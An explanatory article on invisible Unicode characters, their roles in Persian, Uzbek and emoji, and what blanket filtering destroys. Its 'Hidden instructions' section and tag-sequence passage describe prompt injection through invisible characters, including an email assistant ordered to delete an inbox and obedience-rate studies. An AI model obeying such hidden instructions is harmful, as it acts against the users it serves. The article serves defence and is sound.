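# Invisible Unicode characters that text needs, and how to filter them without damaging it

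## What these invisible characters are and why AI applications delete them

Invisible Unicode characters are stored in a text but normally leave no mark of their own on the screen. Unicode, the standard nearly all modern software uses to represent writing, contains several hundred of them. Most have a practical use. Persian spelling uses one to keep two letters from connecting, Arabic and Hebrew texts use others to put punctuation on the correct side of a word, and some emoji need them to merge several pictures into one. Since early 2024, security researchers and attackers have also used such characters to hide instructions to AI systems inside text that looks harmless. A common defence is to delete the characters before the text reaches the AI, which removes the hidden instructions but also changes what some people wrote.

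### Stored characters and drawn shapes

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers. Unicode assigns each character a number called its code point, written as "U+" followed by the number in hexadecimal (base sixteen). The capital letter A is U+0041, and the letter ka in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, is U+0915. The Unicode Consortium (2026), which maintains the standard, counts 172,848 characters in version 18.0.

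Rendering software displays text by matching code points to shapes in a font, but the match is not always one to one. An f followed by an i may appear as a single merged shape, and an Arabic letter changes form depending on the letters beside it. Some code points, including the ones discussed here, produce no shape at all and normally have no width. An ordinary space has a blank shape with a width, so a reader can see the gap and select it.

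Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* links to a text file that a browser displays as a pair of square brackets with nothing between them. A script that prints the name of everything stored in the file finds twelve characters between the brackets, and their names spell out "Language Log". Several readers of the post saw gibberish between the brackets in the same file, because their software had misidentified its encoding and displayed each hidden character as accented letters and boxes.

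Unicode has a formal property for characters that software may leave undrawn, and the Unicode Consortium's *Implementation Guidelines* explain the reasoning behind it. If a phone has no font for Devanagari and shows nothing for the letter ka, the reader will think that no letter is there, so the guidelines recommend showing a placeholder such as a box. The zero-width joiner (ZWJ), an invisible character used to request a closer connection between its neighbours, has no shape of its own even on a phone that supports it. A box would only add clutter, so the guidelines recommend drawing nothing when the phone doesn't support the joiner.

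A default-ignorable character is one that belongs to this second case. Software that does not support it should normally not draw it, though the character may change how its neighbours look. Each version of the standard comes with a data file that contains the exact list. In its documentation for that data, the Unicode Consortium (2026) tells developers to use the published list and not to work out their own. The list covers nearly all "format" characters (those that control layout) and every variation selector. It also covers some ranges that have no characters yet, so that current software will not draw characters added there later.

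The word "ignorable" is a little misleading, because it concerns how characters are drawn and doesn't mean they can be deleted. The list also doesn't match what a given reader can and cannot see. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested how 235 control and format characters displayed in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet-style data file. It counted 130 as invisible, but cautioned that other browsers and editors might show some of these. Ordinary control characters are not default-ignorable. For security reasons, the Unicode guidelines recommend that software show a placeholder for any control characters it cannot interpret.

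Language models process text without drawing it. A program called a tokenizer cuts the stored characters into numbered units, or tokens, and the model works on those. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) examined how tokenizers handle the 256 variation selectors, invisible characters meant to select a particular shape for the character before them. A variation selector after an ordinary letter of the alphabet changes nothing on the screen, but for some of the models, more than 90% of the selectors take up four tokens each.

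### The characters at issue

The code points below, and most of the functions, follow the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the standard.

| Character | Code points | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-width non-joiner (ZWNJ) | U+200C | Asks for two neighbouring characters not to be connected or merged |
| Zero-width joiner (ZWJ) | U+200D | Asks for a closer connection between neighbours, or combines emoji into one picture |
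| Direction marks (LRM, RLM, ALM) | U+200E, U+200F, U+061C | Act as an invisible letter of one direction and so affect where neighbouring punctuation appears |
| Paired direction controls: embeddings and overrides | U+202A, U+202B, U+202D, U+202E; closed by U+202C | Set the direction of all text up to the closing character |
| Paired direction controls: isolates | U+2066 to U+2068; closed by U+2069 | Set the direction of a stretch of text and keep it from disturbing the text around it |
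| Variation selectors, first range | U+FE00 to U+FE0F (16) | Ask for a particular shape of the character before them, such as the emoji or the plain-text style |
| Variation selectors, second range | U+E0100 to U+E01EF (240) | Do the same, mainly for variant forms of Chinese characters |
| Tag characters | U+E0000 to U+E007F | Spell out a region code inside some flag emoji |

A direction mark works alone, but an embedding, override or isolate needs a closing character. The Unicode Consortium requires text-editing software to maintain these pairs correctly, because an unpaired character can disturb the layout of the rest of the paragraph.

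Unicode introduced tag characters so that plain text could carry invisible labels identifying its language. The scheme proved complicated and unnecessary, and Unicode deprecated the characters in version 5.1. It restored all but one of them in versions 8.0 and 9.0 for use in emoji.

A filter may also have to handle other invisible characters. The zero-width space (U+200B) marks where a line may break in languages that do not put spaces between words, such as Thai and Khmer. The word joiner (U+2060) prevents a break, and the soft hyphen (U+00AD) shows a hyphen only if the line breaks there. These characters also matter for layout, but the characters in the table pose the harder problems of spelling and meaning.

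### Hidden instructions

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model follows an attacker's instructions. It is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the text it should process in the same input. In Cisco's example, an application tells a model to translate whatever the user types into French. If the user types an instruction to ignore the translation and print something else, the model may do so.

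A person who looks at such an input can see that something is wrong with it, unless the instructions are written in invisible characters. In January 2024 the researcher Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT would act on instructions written in tag characters, which most programs do not display. In the general pattern described by Microsoft (2026), an attacker puts the hidden text in a web page, document or email. A person sees nothing unusual, but an assistant that takes in the raw text may follow the instructions. *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives the example of an email assistant that can delete messages. The user asks it to summarize a dull email, which contains an invisible order to delete the whole inbox.

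How often models obey invisible instructions depends heavily on the set-up. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic thirty trivia questions. Each question carried an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer, so a model that gave that answer had read the hidden text and obeyed it. When the models had no hint of the hidden text and could not run code, they obeyed in at most 1.1% of cases. With a tool for running Python but still no hint, the rate was between 0 and 11%. It reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations, in which the model had the tool and the prompt explained how to decode the message.

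Graves notes that someone who controls only a web page or an email cannot put that explanation into the prompt. The highest figures therefore measure what the models can decode, much more than how often a simple attack would succeed. The five models, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4, are no longer current, and the rates for newer ones could be higher or lower. Still, even a low rate can cause trouble when an assistant reads thousands of emails and can run code.

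Graves hid the instructions in two ways. One used tag characters, which hardly anyone needs except for a few flag emoji. The other relied partly on the ZWNJ, which is part of normal Persian spelling. A developer who wants to block both methods will be tempted to delete both kinds of character.

Such a list would also stop senders from using invisible characters to evade spam filters. On 8 February 2026, a Microsoft detection rule for tag characters in email matched roughly 21,000 messages, and the next day it matched more than 1.3 million. Most came from a phishing campaign about business loans. In the messages that Microsoft sampled, the senders had put an invisible character in the middle of words like "funding" so that a spam filter searching for the word would not find it. None of the sampled messages contained instructions to an AI. Microsoft caught over 99% of the messages with defences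 that did not rely on the tag characters.

### Blanket stripping

Blanket stripping means deleting every occurrence of a listed invisible character, regardless of the surrounding text. Microsoft recommends something close to this, stripping or normalising tag characters and other invisible code points before a message reaches spam filters or an AI assistant.

Developers like the method because it is simple, fast and predictable. The program fits in a few lines, and Cisco, which publishes one for tag characters, calls the job "relatively straightforward". It only has to compare each character's number with a list. A simple test can confirm that no listed character is left, however the attacker phrased the instruction. A filter that tries to recognise malicious wording can't offer that assurance. The method also requires no knowledge of scripts, so a developer who knows no Persian or Malayalam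 can write the filter in an afternoon and be confident that it blocks the attack.

The Unicode Standard says that a spell-checker or search function should normally filter out ZWJ and ZWNJ when looking for matches, but warns that in some scripts, especially Indic ones, "blind filtering" of the two can erase distinctions that matter to the user. A search function discards its filtered copy after finding the word. An AI application that strips its input passes the altered copy to the model, which then translates, corrects or quotes text that differs from what the user wrote.

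Unicode normalisation, the standard procedure for turning different encodings of the same text into a single form, does not solve the filtering problem. Its usual forms leave joiners and direction controls in place, and Unicode designed variation sequences (a character plus its selector) to survive it. toNFKC_CaseFold, a stronger operation for comparing identifiers, removes every default-ignorable character, including those the text needs, and also erases the difference between capital and small letters.

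The flag of Wales shows the cost in a single character's width. The emoji consists of a black flag, five tag characters that spell the region code "gbwls", and a tag character that ends the sequence:

- Before: U+1F3F4 U+E0067 U+E0062 U+E0077 U+E006C U+E0073 U+E007F, which a phone draws as the Welsh flag.
- After: U+1F3F4, which a phone draws as a plain black flag.

The first version of Microsoft's detection rule flagged every message that contained a tag character, so it repeatedly flagged innocent emails with the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. Microsoft then made an exception for those flags. AWS's sample filter deletes them, which AWS considers acceptable because the loss affects few flags and little important business.

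That is perhaps acceptable when it affects only three flags, but it seems much worse for a character that Persian speakers type in everyday words. Graves recommends that developers filter hidden text but warns that removing all zero-width characters could break Indic scripts and emoji. Many invisible characters, however, can be deleted without changing the visible text, such as a ZWJ between two Latin x's or a variation selector after a character with which it forms no listed sequence. Blanket stripping removes both the characters that affect the display and those that don't, so a less destructive filter would have to identify which occurrences it can safely remove.

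## The zero-width non-joiner in Persian and other Arabic-script languages

Deleting the ZWNJ from a Persian word usually produces a misspelling that readers can still understand, but occasionally produces a different word. Both effects result from how letters connect in the Arabic script, which Persian uses with a few letters of its own.

### How letters connect

The Arabic script is cursive in print as well as in handwriting, and most letters have four shapes: isolated when the letter stands alone, initial when it connects only to the next letter, final when it connects only to the previous letter, and medial when it connects to both. Unicode text normally uses the same code point for all four shapes, and the rendering software selects which one to draw.

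For this, the software needs each letter's joining type, the Unicode property that records which sides of the letter can connect. The script runs from right to left, so a letter's right side faces the previous letter.

| Joining type | Behaviour | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-joining | Connects to the previous and the next letter | Noon, meem, heh, Farsi yeh |
| Right-joining | Connects to the previous letter only | Alef, reh, waw |
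| Transparent | Has no influence; the letters around it connect as if it were absent | Vowel marks, direction marks |
| Non-joining | Connects to nothing | Space, Latin letters, ZWNJ |
| Join-causing | Makes a neighbouring letter take a connected shape | ZWJ |

A left-joining type also exists, but no Persian letter has it.

For each letter in a word, the software looks at the previous character, skipping any transparent ones, and checks whether that character can connect on its left and the current letter on its right. If both can, they join. It then does the same check with the next character, and the two results determine the letter's shape.

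The Unicode Consortium explains that the ZWNJ typically changes a letter's context without changing the process that selects the letter's shape. The letter before the ZWNJ cannot connect to it, so that letter takes the shape it would have at the end of a word, and the letter after the ZWNJ takes the shape it would have at the beginning of one. A space would have the same effect on the shapes but, unlike the ZWNJ, would also add a gap and divide the word in two. Software should ignore the ZWNJ when deciding where a word ends or where a line may break.

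The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39, contains a pair of Persian words that differ only in this character:

- "Names of" (نامهای): U+0646 U+0627 U+0645 U+0647 U+0627 U+06CC, which are noon, alef, meem, heh, alef and Farsi yeh.
- "A letter", of the kind one posts (نامه‌ای): U+0646 U+0627 U+0645 U+0647 U+200C U+0627 U+06CC, the same six letters with a ZWNJ after heh.

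The first three letters look the same in both words. In "names of", heh connects to the meem before it and the alef after it, so it takes its medial shape. In "a letter", the ZWNJ keeps heh from connecting to the alef, so heh takes its final shape and the alef stands alone. The last letter, yeh, is isolated in both words because alef never connects to the letter after it.

A filter that deletes the ZWNJ therefore turns "a letter" into "names of". Many writers also spell "names of" with a ZWNJ, placing it after meem, before the plural ending (نام‌های). Deleting the character from that spelling and from "a letter" leaves the same six code points, which could mean either. A reader who sees "yesterday I wrote names of to my mother" can guess what the writer meant, but the stored text no longer distinguishes the two words.

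### Verbs, plurals and compounds

Most Persian ZWNJs separate the parts of a single word rather than one word from another. They stand between a verb and its prefix *mi-* (which marks the present tense, among other things), between a noun and its plural ending *-hā*, or between the two halves of a compound.

| Word | With ZWNJ | ZWNJ deleted | Space instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| *mi-ravam*, "I go" | می‌روم | میروم | می روم |
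| *ketāb-hā*, "books" | کتاب‌ها | کتابها | کتاب ها |
| *khāne-hā*, "houses" | خانه‌ها | خانهها | خانه ها |
| *ketāb-forush*, "bookseller" | کتاب‌فروش | کتابفروش | کتاب فروش |

Deleting the ZWNJ from any of these words misspells it but doesn't change its meaning. How bad the misspelling looks depends on the word and the reader. In "houses", two hehs join, which is awkward to read, while a joined "books" is much less conspicuous.

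Sources on Persian also disagree about what counts as an error. According to *A Comprehensive Approach to Misspelling Correction with BERT and Levenshtein Distance* (2024), formal writing requires the ZWNJ in the plural of the word for "sentence", and the joined and spaced forms are both incorrect. *TARAZ* (2026), a test of how well language models know Persian culture, treats the ZWNJ as optional and accepts several valid spellings of one word. Published texts mix the styles. r12a's *Persian (draft)*, an online guide to the script, includes a sample from a translation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that joins *mi-* to the verb in "everyone can" but uses a ZWNJ in the plural "freedoms" later in the same sentence.

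The form with a space looks closer to the correct one, since the letters keep their unconnected shapes, but it does more damage to the structure of the text. Software counts two words, and a line can end between *mi-* and its verb. *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025) points out that Tajik, a variety of Persian in the Cyrillic alphabet, generally writes as one word what Persian writes with a ZWNJ. For example, "houses" is *хонаҳо*.

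In some compounds the choice between ZWNJ and space depends on grammar. Doostmohammadi, Nassajian and Rahimi (2020), in *Joint Persian Word Segmentation Correction and Zero-Width Non-Joiner Recognition Using BERT*, trained a program to put both characters in the right places. It had difficulty with *kharidāri-shode* ("bought"), which is written with a ZWNJ when it is a compound adjective and with a space when it is part of a verb.

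The Academy of Persian Language and Literature has official rules for this, but Doostmohammadi and colleagues report that few people follow them, even in formal writing. Informal writers often omit the ZWNJ or type a space instead, as *ParsTranslit* (2025) also notes. Others use too many, for example by putting one between a first name and a surname. A filter will therefore encounter Persian text with missing or oddly placed ZWNJs, and both are weak evidence that someone is hiding something.

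### The joiner in dates, and another language

The ZWJ has a much smaller role in Persian. Writers abbreviate "Hijri", the name of the Islamic calendar, to the letter heh beside the year. They use the shape heh takes at the start of a word, because its isolated shape is a small loop that a reader could mistake for the digit five. No letter follows for heh to connect to, so writers add a ZWJ (U+0647 U+200D) to produce this shape. If a filter removes the ZWJ, heh goes back to the loop, and the abbreviation is still spelled correctly but is less clear next to a number.

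Other languages in the Arabic script have their own rules for the ZWNJ. Southern Uzbek, a Turkic language with about five million speakers in Afghanistan, requires it in places that a writer can predict from the sound of the word. *Filling the Gap for Uzbek* (Mamasaidov, Aral and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the occupational suffix *-chi*. The suffix needs a ZWNJ after a stem that ends in a vowel, as in *choyxona-chi* (teahouse keeper), but connects directly after a consonant, as in *adabiyotchi* (writer). Prefixes such as *be-* ("without") also take a ZWNJ.

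Mamasaidov and colleagues also measured what happens when software loses the character. They trained a translation model, NLLB-200, on 39,994 pairs of sentences and phrases, most of them from Northern and Southern Uzbek editions of the same books. The model's tokenizer replaces every ZWNJ with an ordinary space, so the model could not learn where Southern Uzbek needs a ZWNJ. They then wrote a small program that guesses where ZWNJs are missing and corrects the finished translation.

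For translations from Northern Uzbek, the correction raised the BLEU score from 25.99 to 34.31. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many words and short phrases exactly match a human translation. A score based mostly on characters rose less, from 66.44 to 71.11. Mamasaidov and colleagues conclude that the gain came mainly from word boundaries and that the translations themselves were no better. The result shows how much of the output in such a language is misspelled if the software cannot produce the ZWNJ, but it is little evidence of how well a model understands text without the character.

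### From "pseudo space" to Shift+Space

Iranian computers needed a ZWNJ only after their encodings stopped storing the shapes of letters. Earlier encodings had more than one code for a letter. The common Iran System encoding used up to four per letter, according to a mailing-list message by Pournader (2000), and the 1988 national standard, ISIRI 2900, used two. A typist or a program could keep *mi-* from joining its verb by choosing an unconnected shape.

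The next national standard, ISIRI 3342 of December 1992, gave each letter one code and left its shape to the rendering software. That made text easier to search and sort, but the software would connect every pair of letters that could connect. The standard therefore added two invisible characters, "pseudo space" at byte A1 and "pseudo connection" at byte A2. According to a chronology kept by Persian Computing, a community of developers, these later became Unicode's ZWNJ and ZWJ. Pournader also names ISIRI 3342 as their source, and the Unicode Standard still includes two illustrations adapted from that standard. The borrowing may have been less direct, however, since the first volume of Unicode came out in 1991, a year before the Iranian standard. In 2002 Iran adopted ISIRI 6219, a standard based on Unicode, according to ISIRI's *Notice of Publication* (2002).

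The ZWNJ remained hard to type even after it was standardized. According to a LibreOffice bug report, the combination on Microsoft's Persian keyboard for Windows is Ctrl+Shift+2, which is awkward for a character that many Persian verbs contain. The Iranian keyboard standard ISIRI 9147 followed in April 2007, and in 2008 the developer Ehsan Akhgari published a version for Windows with the ZWNJ on Shift+Space. Microsoft added a standard Persian layout in 2014, and Apple added a Persian keyboard to the iPhone in 2017. Many phone keyboards now have a ZWNJ key next to the space bar, and Doostmohammadi and colleagues attribute some stray ZWNJs to this placement.

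### How often the character occurs

The largest count comes from *H-Net++* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2025), which found at least one ZWNJ in 89.2% of the 2.32 million Persian documents assembled to train a small language model. The share is probably lower for everyday messages, because the documents averaged about 670 tokens and the collection favours formal writing.

A smaller collection from Afghanistan suggests the same. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026) analysed written responses in Dari, the Afghan variety of Persian, and found a ZWNJ in 38% of them. It advises other researchers to replace the character with a space before tokenizing. That may suit a program that only sorts responses by topic, but in an AI assistant it would produce the misspellings in the last column of the table above.

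Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama also give a ZWNJ percentage for each kind of text: 3.2% on Twitter, roughly 10% to 12% in news and 16.8% in poetry. They do not say whether this is a percentage of words, tokens or something else, so the ranking is more useful than the figures.

By their count, 45.2% of all ZWNJs stand in compounds, 28.7% in verbs, 15.3% before plural endings and 7.8% with other affixes. The examples give some reason for caution about these categories. The one for compounds is *dāneshgāh*, "university", which Persian writers normally spell without a ZWNJ. The one for affixes is *nā-omid*, "hopeless", where the ZWNJ would follow an alef. Alef does not connect to the next letter, so this ZWNJ changes nothing on the screen, and a rule that allows the character only between letters that would otherwise connect rejects it.

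### What language models do with it

Whether a model can detect a deleted ZWNJ depends first on its tokenizer. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2025) compared fourteen tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3. Twelve keep zero-width characters, either as tokens or as raw bytes. The other two, from the older models mBERT and XGLM, remove them or replace them with something else. For most models, then, *mi-ravam* with and without its ZWNJ are two different inputs. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) likewise warns that a tokenizer may treat the standard and informal spellings of this verb differently unless researchers normalise them first.

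Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. They asked each model forty simple multiple-choice questions, such as the capital of France, then repeated the questions with zero-width characters inserted. In Persian, the models lost 24% of their accuracy on average, roughly a fall from 78% correct to 59%. In Chinese, where these characters have no role in spelling, the models' accuracy did not fall. Altıntaş and colleagues think accuracy fell in Persian because misplaced characters can disturb both the connections between letters and the boundaries between words.

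The model with mBERT's tokenizer lost the least in Persian, 9%, and the one with Qwen 3's lost the most, 38%. These results don't establish that removing the characters protects a model, because XGLM's tokenizer also removes or replaces them, and its model lost 19%, more than the model with TokenMonster's tokenizer, which keeps them. The test had forty questions, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

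This experiment added characters that did not belong in the text, whereas a filter removes characters that do. Removal could have a smaller effect, because informal Persian often omits the ZWNJ and a model has probably seen such spellings in training. *H-Net++* comes a little closer to testing removal, because its tests include "ZWNJ corruption". The models that rely on a tokenizer did very badly once the corruption passed 20%, while Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama's byte-level model still got more than half its answers right at 40%. They do not explain whether corrupting a ZWNJ meant deleting, moving or replacing it, and all the models they compared had 300 million parameters or fewer.

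Another result from the same work suggests that the ZWNJ carries a modest amount of information. The model has a special input that marks each ZWNJ. Without that input, its average score on a set of Persian language tasks fell from 76.6 to 75.9. The ZWNJs were still in the text, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of removing them.

None of these studies deleted every ZWNJ from Persian prompts and compared a current model's answers before and after, which is the simple test a developer would want. The models they tested are far smaller or older than the ones people now use. A large model may well answer questions about the stripped text almost as well as before, though it still could not quote the original spelling.

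An application could try to restore ZWNJs after filtering. Doostmohammadi and colleagues tested a harder task. They removed all spaces and ZWNJs from a text and had a model based on BERT, an early language model, restore both. They measured its accuracy with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when the model misses a ZWNJ or inserts a wrong one. For ZWNJs, the model scored 0.93 on a carefully edited collection and 0.80 on 500 deliberately difficult sentences from Twitter, news sites and forums.

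As originally written, those 500 sentences scored only 0.57 against the corrected version, so the program's spelling was better than the writers'. This helps someone who wants clean text but is a drawback for someone who wants the original. Parsivar, a conventional Persian correction tool, made the sentences worse, with a score of 0.24. The BERT models' ZWNJ errors were mostly confusions between a ZWNJ and no character. When a ZWNJ is omitted, the letters run together, as they did when the filter removed it.

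## Joiners, variation selectors and tag characters in emoji

Deleting a ZWNJ from a Persian word makes letters run together, whereas deleting a ZWJ from an emoji splits one picture into several, so a woman astronaut becomes a woman next to a rocket. Emoji can also contain variation selectors, whose loss may change only a colour, and tag characters, which distinguish flags such as that of Wales from a plain black flag.

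### How several code points form one emoji

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2026), or Unicode Technical Standard 51, sets the rules for emoji. Many emoji are a single code point, such as the rocket (U+1F680). Others are sequences of several code points that look and behave like one character.

| Kind of sequence | Parts, in order | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|
| Skin tone | A person or body part, then one of five skin-tone modifiers | None |
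| Country flag | Two special letters that spell a country code | None |
| Symbol in emoji style | A symbol, then U+FE0F | Variation selector |
| Keycap | A digit, # or *, then U+FE0F, then U+20E3 (the outline of a key) | Variation selector |
| Regional flag | A black flag, tag characters that spell a region code, then U+E007F | Tag characters |
| ZWJ sequence | Two or more emoji, each of which may be a sequence itself, with a ZWJ between neighbours | ZWJ, sometimes with the others |

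Skin tones and the flags of most countries therefore survive a filter that deletes only invisible characters.

To find where an emoji ends, software starts at an emoji character and checks what follows. A skin-tone modifier, a U+FE0F or a run of tag characters belongs to the same emoji. If a ZWJ comes next, with another emoji after it, the software adds both and repeats the check. The collected characters form one grapheme cluster, Unicode's term for what a reader sees as a single character. The cursor should move past the whole cluster at once, and a line should never break inside it.

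The font matters only after that. If it has a picture for the complete sequence, the software draws that picture. Otherwise the software ignores the ZWJs and draws the parts side by side. A phone without a pirate flag in its font shows a black flag followed by a skull and crossbones. The cursor still won't stop between them, which may puzzle the user.

With this method, Unicode can add an emoji without assigning it a new code point. For example, the ballet dancer added in 2025 is a person joined to a pair of ballet shoes, according to Emojipedia's *What's New In Unicode 17.0* (2025).

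### Four emoji taken apart

These four emoji contain all three kinds of invisible character:

- Woman astronaut: U+1F469 (woman), U+200D (ZWJ), U+1F680 (rocket).
- Rainbow flag: U+1F3F3 (white flag), U+FE0F (variation selector), U+200D (ZWJ), U+1F308 (rainbow).
- Red heart: U+2764 (heart), U+FE0F (variation selector).
- Flag of Scotland: U+1F3F4 (black flag), U+E0067 U+E0062 U+E0073 U+E0063 U+E0074 (tag letters g, b, s, c and t), U+E007F (the closing tag).

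The next table gives what a reader sees after a filter has deleted one kind of character or all of them.

| Emoji | Only ZWJ deleted | Only variation selectors deleted | Only tag characters deleted | All three deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman astronaut | Woman, rocket | No change | No change | Woman, rocket |
| Rainbow flag | White flag, rainbow | Rainbow flag on some systems; white flag and rainbow on others | No change | White flag (perhaps in plain style), rainbow |
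| Red heart | No change | Heart, perhaps in plain style | No change | Heart, perhaps in plain style |
| Flag of Scotland | No change | No change | Black flag | Black flag |

When a filter deletes the ZWJ, the combined emoji splits into its parts. The astronaut becomes a woman and a rocket, though many readers will still guess the profession. The rainbow flag becomes a white flag and a rainbow, which is harder to guess because a white flag by itself commonly means surrender. The stored text also becomes ambiguous, much like the Persian "names of" and "a letter", because it is now identical to a message in which somebody typed a woman and a rocket on purpose.

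Removing the ZWJs from a family emoji loses the relationship between its members. *Assessing Emoji Use in Modern Text Processing Tools* (2021) breaks one family emoji down into man, woman, girl and boy, with a ZWJ between each. Without the three ZWJs, it becomes a row of four separate people.

Deleting the ZWJ from a gendered emoji usually preserves the gender, but as a separate sign. A woman runner is encoded as a runner, a ZWJ and a female sign, so without the ZWJ it becomes a runner followed by a female sign. The plain runner should look neither male nor female, but the Unicode Consortium notes that many companies used to draw such figures as a man or a woman. On a system that draws the plain detective as a man, a woman detective without the ZWJ would appear as a male detective followed by a female sign.

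ZWJ sequences can also set an emoji's colour or the direction it faces. A black cat is a cat joined to a black square, and a runner facing right is a runner joined to an arrow. Direction can affect meaning. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a writer puts a swimmer before a crocodile to show the swimmer escaping, which makes sense only if the swimmer faces away from the crocodile.

Removing tag characters is the only case in which the meaning is lost completely. In a list of rugby results that identifies teams only by flag, England, Scotland and Wales would all have the same black flag, and neither a person nor a model could tell who had won.

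### Emoji style and text style

Many emoji are symbols that Unicode contained before phones began to draw them in colour. The pencil (U+270F), for instance, dates from 1991. Such a character can have a text presentation, which is a simple shape in the colour of the surrounding text, or an emoji presentation, which has its own colours. A writer can request the text presentation by adding U+FE0E, or the emoji presentation by adding U+FE0F.

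Without a selector, how a character looks depends on its default style and on where it appears. The heart defaults to text style. The Unicode Consortium says a heart without its selector will typically still be colourful in a chat but plain in a technical document or on a web page. A developer who tests a filter in a chat window could easily miss the change.

Removing a variation selector from an emoji mostly affects its style. The Unicode Consortium's *Variation Sequences* explains that Unicode defines a variation sequence only when the base character alone would be a harmless substitute, ideally one that many readers wouldn't notice. Emoji stretch that principle somewhat, because most people will notice that a red heart has turned black, and some use a black heart to express grief.

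Keycaps lose even less when a filter deletes the variation selector. The keycap for 1 consists of the digit (U+0031), the variation selector (U+FE0F) and the outline (U+20E3). Without the selector, the digit and outline remain, though they may appear in plain style, so a list numbered with keycaps keeps its numbers.

Deleting U+FE0E can turn a plain symbol into a colourful picture. This could be a nuisance in program code, where the selector can show that a symbol is part of the syntax and not an emoji. U+FE0E also breaks up any ZWJ sequence that contains it. If it follows the white flag in a rainbow flag sequence, the software should draw a white flag and a rainbow separately. A filter that deletes variation selectors but keeps ZWJs could therefore produce a rainbow flag where the original showed two separate symbols.

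Deleting the selector from the full rainbow flag causes the milder problem listed in the table. Unicode calls a ZWJ sequence "fully-qualified" if it has all the selectors it should have. Keyboards should produce only fully-qualified sequences, but developers may choose whether to draw incomplete ones the same way. The deletion may therefore have no effect on one phone and split the flag on another.

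### Well-formed and recommended sequences

A sequence is well-formed if Unicode's grammar allows the order of its parts. For example, a cat, a ZWJ and a slice of pizza make a well-formed ZWJ sequence, although a phone will almost certainly draw the cat and the pizza as two separate emoji. Unicode also publishes a much narrower list of emoji "recommended for general interchange", which it intends many platforms to support.

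Flags with tag characters have to pass another test between these two, because the region code must be a real one. The Unicode Consortium's examples show the difference:

| Sequence | Well-formed | Valid | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black flag, "gbsct", closing tag (Scotland) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Black flag, "usca", closing tag (California) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Black flag, "uksct", closing tag (no region has the code "uk") | Yes | No | No |
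| Man, "usca", closing tag | Yes | No | No |
| Black flag, "usca", no closing tag | No | No | No |

The only recommended flags made with tag characters are those of England, Scotland and Wales. A valid tag sequence can have no more than 32 code points, but the grammar sets no limit on length. It accepts any emoji followed by any run of tag characters for ordinary letters, digits, spaces and punctuation, and then a closing tag. An attacker could therefore hide a paragraph of instructions behind a smiling face and still have a well-formed sequence. Software that supports tag sequences should display a warning picture for an invalid one, but other software will show only the face. A filter that keeps flags by checking only that they are well-formed would also keep the hidden instructions.

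*Digital Skin, Digital Bias* (Li, Meka and colleagues, 2026) gives a total of 3,953 recommended emoji for Unicode 17.0, about half of them with a skin tone. The Unicode Consortium's pre-release chart for version 18.0, *Emoji Recently Added, v18.0α*, adds nine new characters, including a pickle and a lighthouse, and ten skin-tone variants of two new thumb signs, bringing the total to 3,972. None of the nineteen additions contains a ZWJ. The recommended ZWJ sequences are listed in a separate data file, emoji-zwj-sequences.txt, and in version 18.0 they include 108 that set a direction and four that set a colour.

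A sequence that is missing from the lists may be harmless. Converting text to lower case can produce one. For example, the circled capital M has an emoji style but the circled small m does not, so a selector that followed the capital has no effect after the conversion. Older text may also have a U+FE0F between a hand and its skin tone, where Unicode no longer recommends it. Long runs of selectors are more suspicious. In its announcement of version 18.0, the Unicode Consortium mentions new advice to make improper selectors visible, because research has shown that invisible sequences of them can be used against AI applications.

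### How much the loss matters

Some of this damage is arguably acceptable. An assistant that summarises a contract or finds a date in an email rarely needs to know whether an emoji showed an astronaut or a person followed by a rocket. Unicode also advises developers to define a ZWJ sequence only if the separate parts "would also make sense to a recipient", so a filtered message should still be understandable. Its reader sees roughly what an old phone would have shown.

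A model may also recover the meaning from the parts. Li and colleagues explain that tokenizers divide emoji into smaller units, so a model can represent combinations that were not in its training data. Without the ZWJ, the units for the woman and the rocket are still next to each other and in the same order. A current model has very likely seen enough emoji to connect them with an astronaut, at least when the rest of the message is about space.

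Nobody seems to have published a test that asks a model the same questions about emoji with and without their invisible characters. The closest results come from experiments with other aims. *EmojiLM* (2023) trained models to translate between English and emoji. It split each composed emoji into its parts, with a ZWJ between them, to help the models learn how the parts combine. This was a design choice for BART and T5, two older language models, so it provides little evidence about whether a current model needs the joiner.

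*Emojis Decoded* (2024) removed entire emoji from tweets and had ChatGPT classify the sentiment again. The label changed for 19.5% of tweets with GPT-3.5 and 18.1% with GPT-4. Some of these changes were probably correct, because a tweet may express a different feeling without its emoji. The experiment is good evidence that emoji can affect a model's answer, but it greatly overstates the effect of filtering invisible characters. Its examples include the weary face and the smiling face with heart eyes, which are single code points that such a filter leaves alone.

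Programs can easily miscount emoji. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) asked several models to express the emotion of a sentence in one to five emoji. Counting code points instead of complete emoji raised the average count by 15%, with increases ranging from 5.4% for Claude 3 Haiku to 31.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Skin tones account for some of the increase. If a filter deletes the ZWJs from a model's answer, even a program that counts complete emoji will count a family of four as four emoji instead of one.

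Accepting the loss is much harder to justify when the application returns the text to people. A translation tool that turns the rainbow flag in someone's profile into a white flag and a rainbow makes a visible mistake, even if the model understood the original. Such emoji are not especially rare. *Assessing Emoji Use in Modern Text Processing Tools* found substantial numbers of tweets containing even the less common kinds of emoji it examined, including ZWJ sequences.

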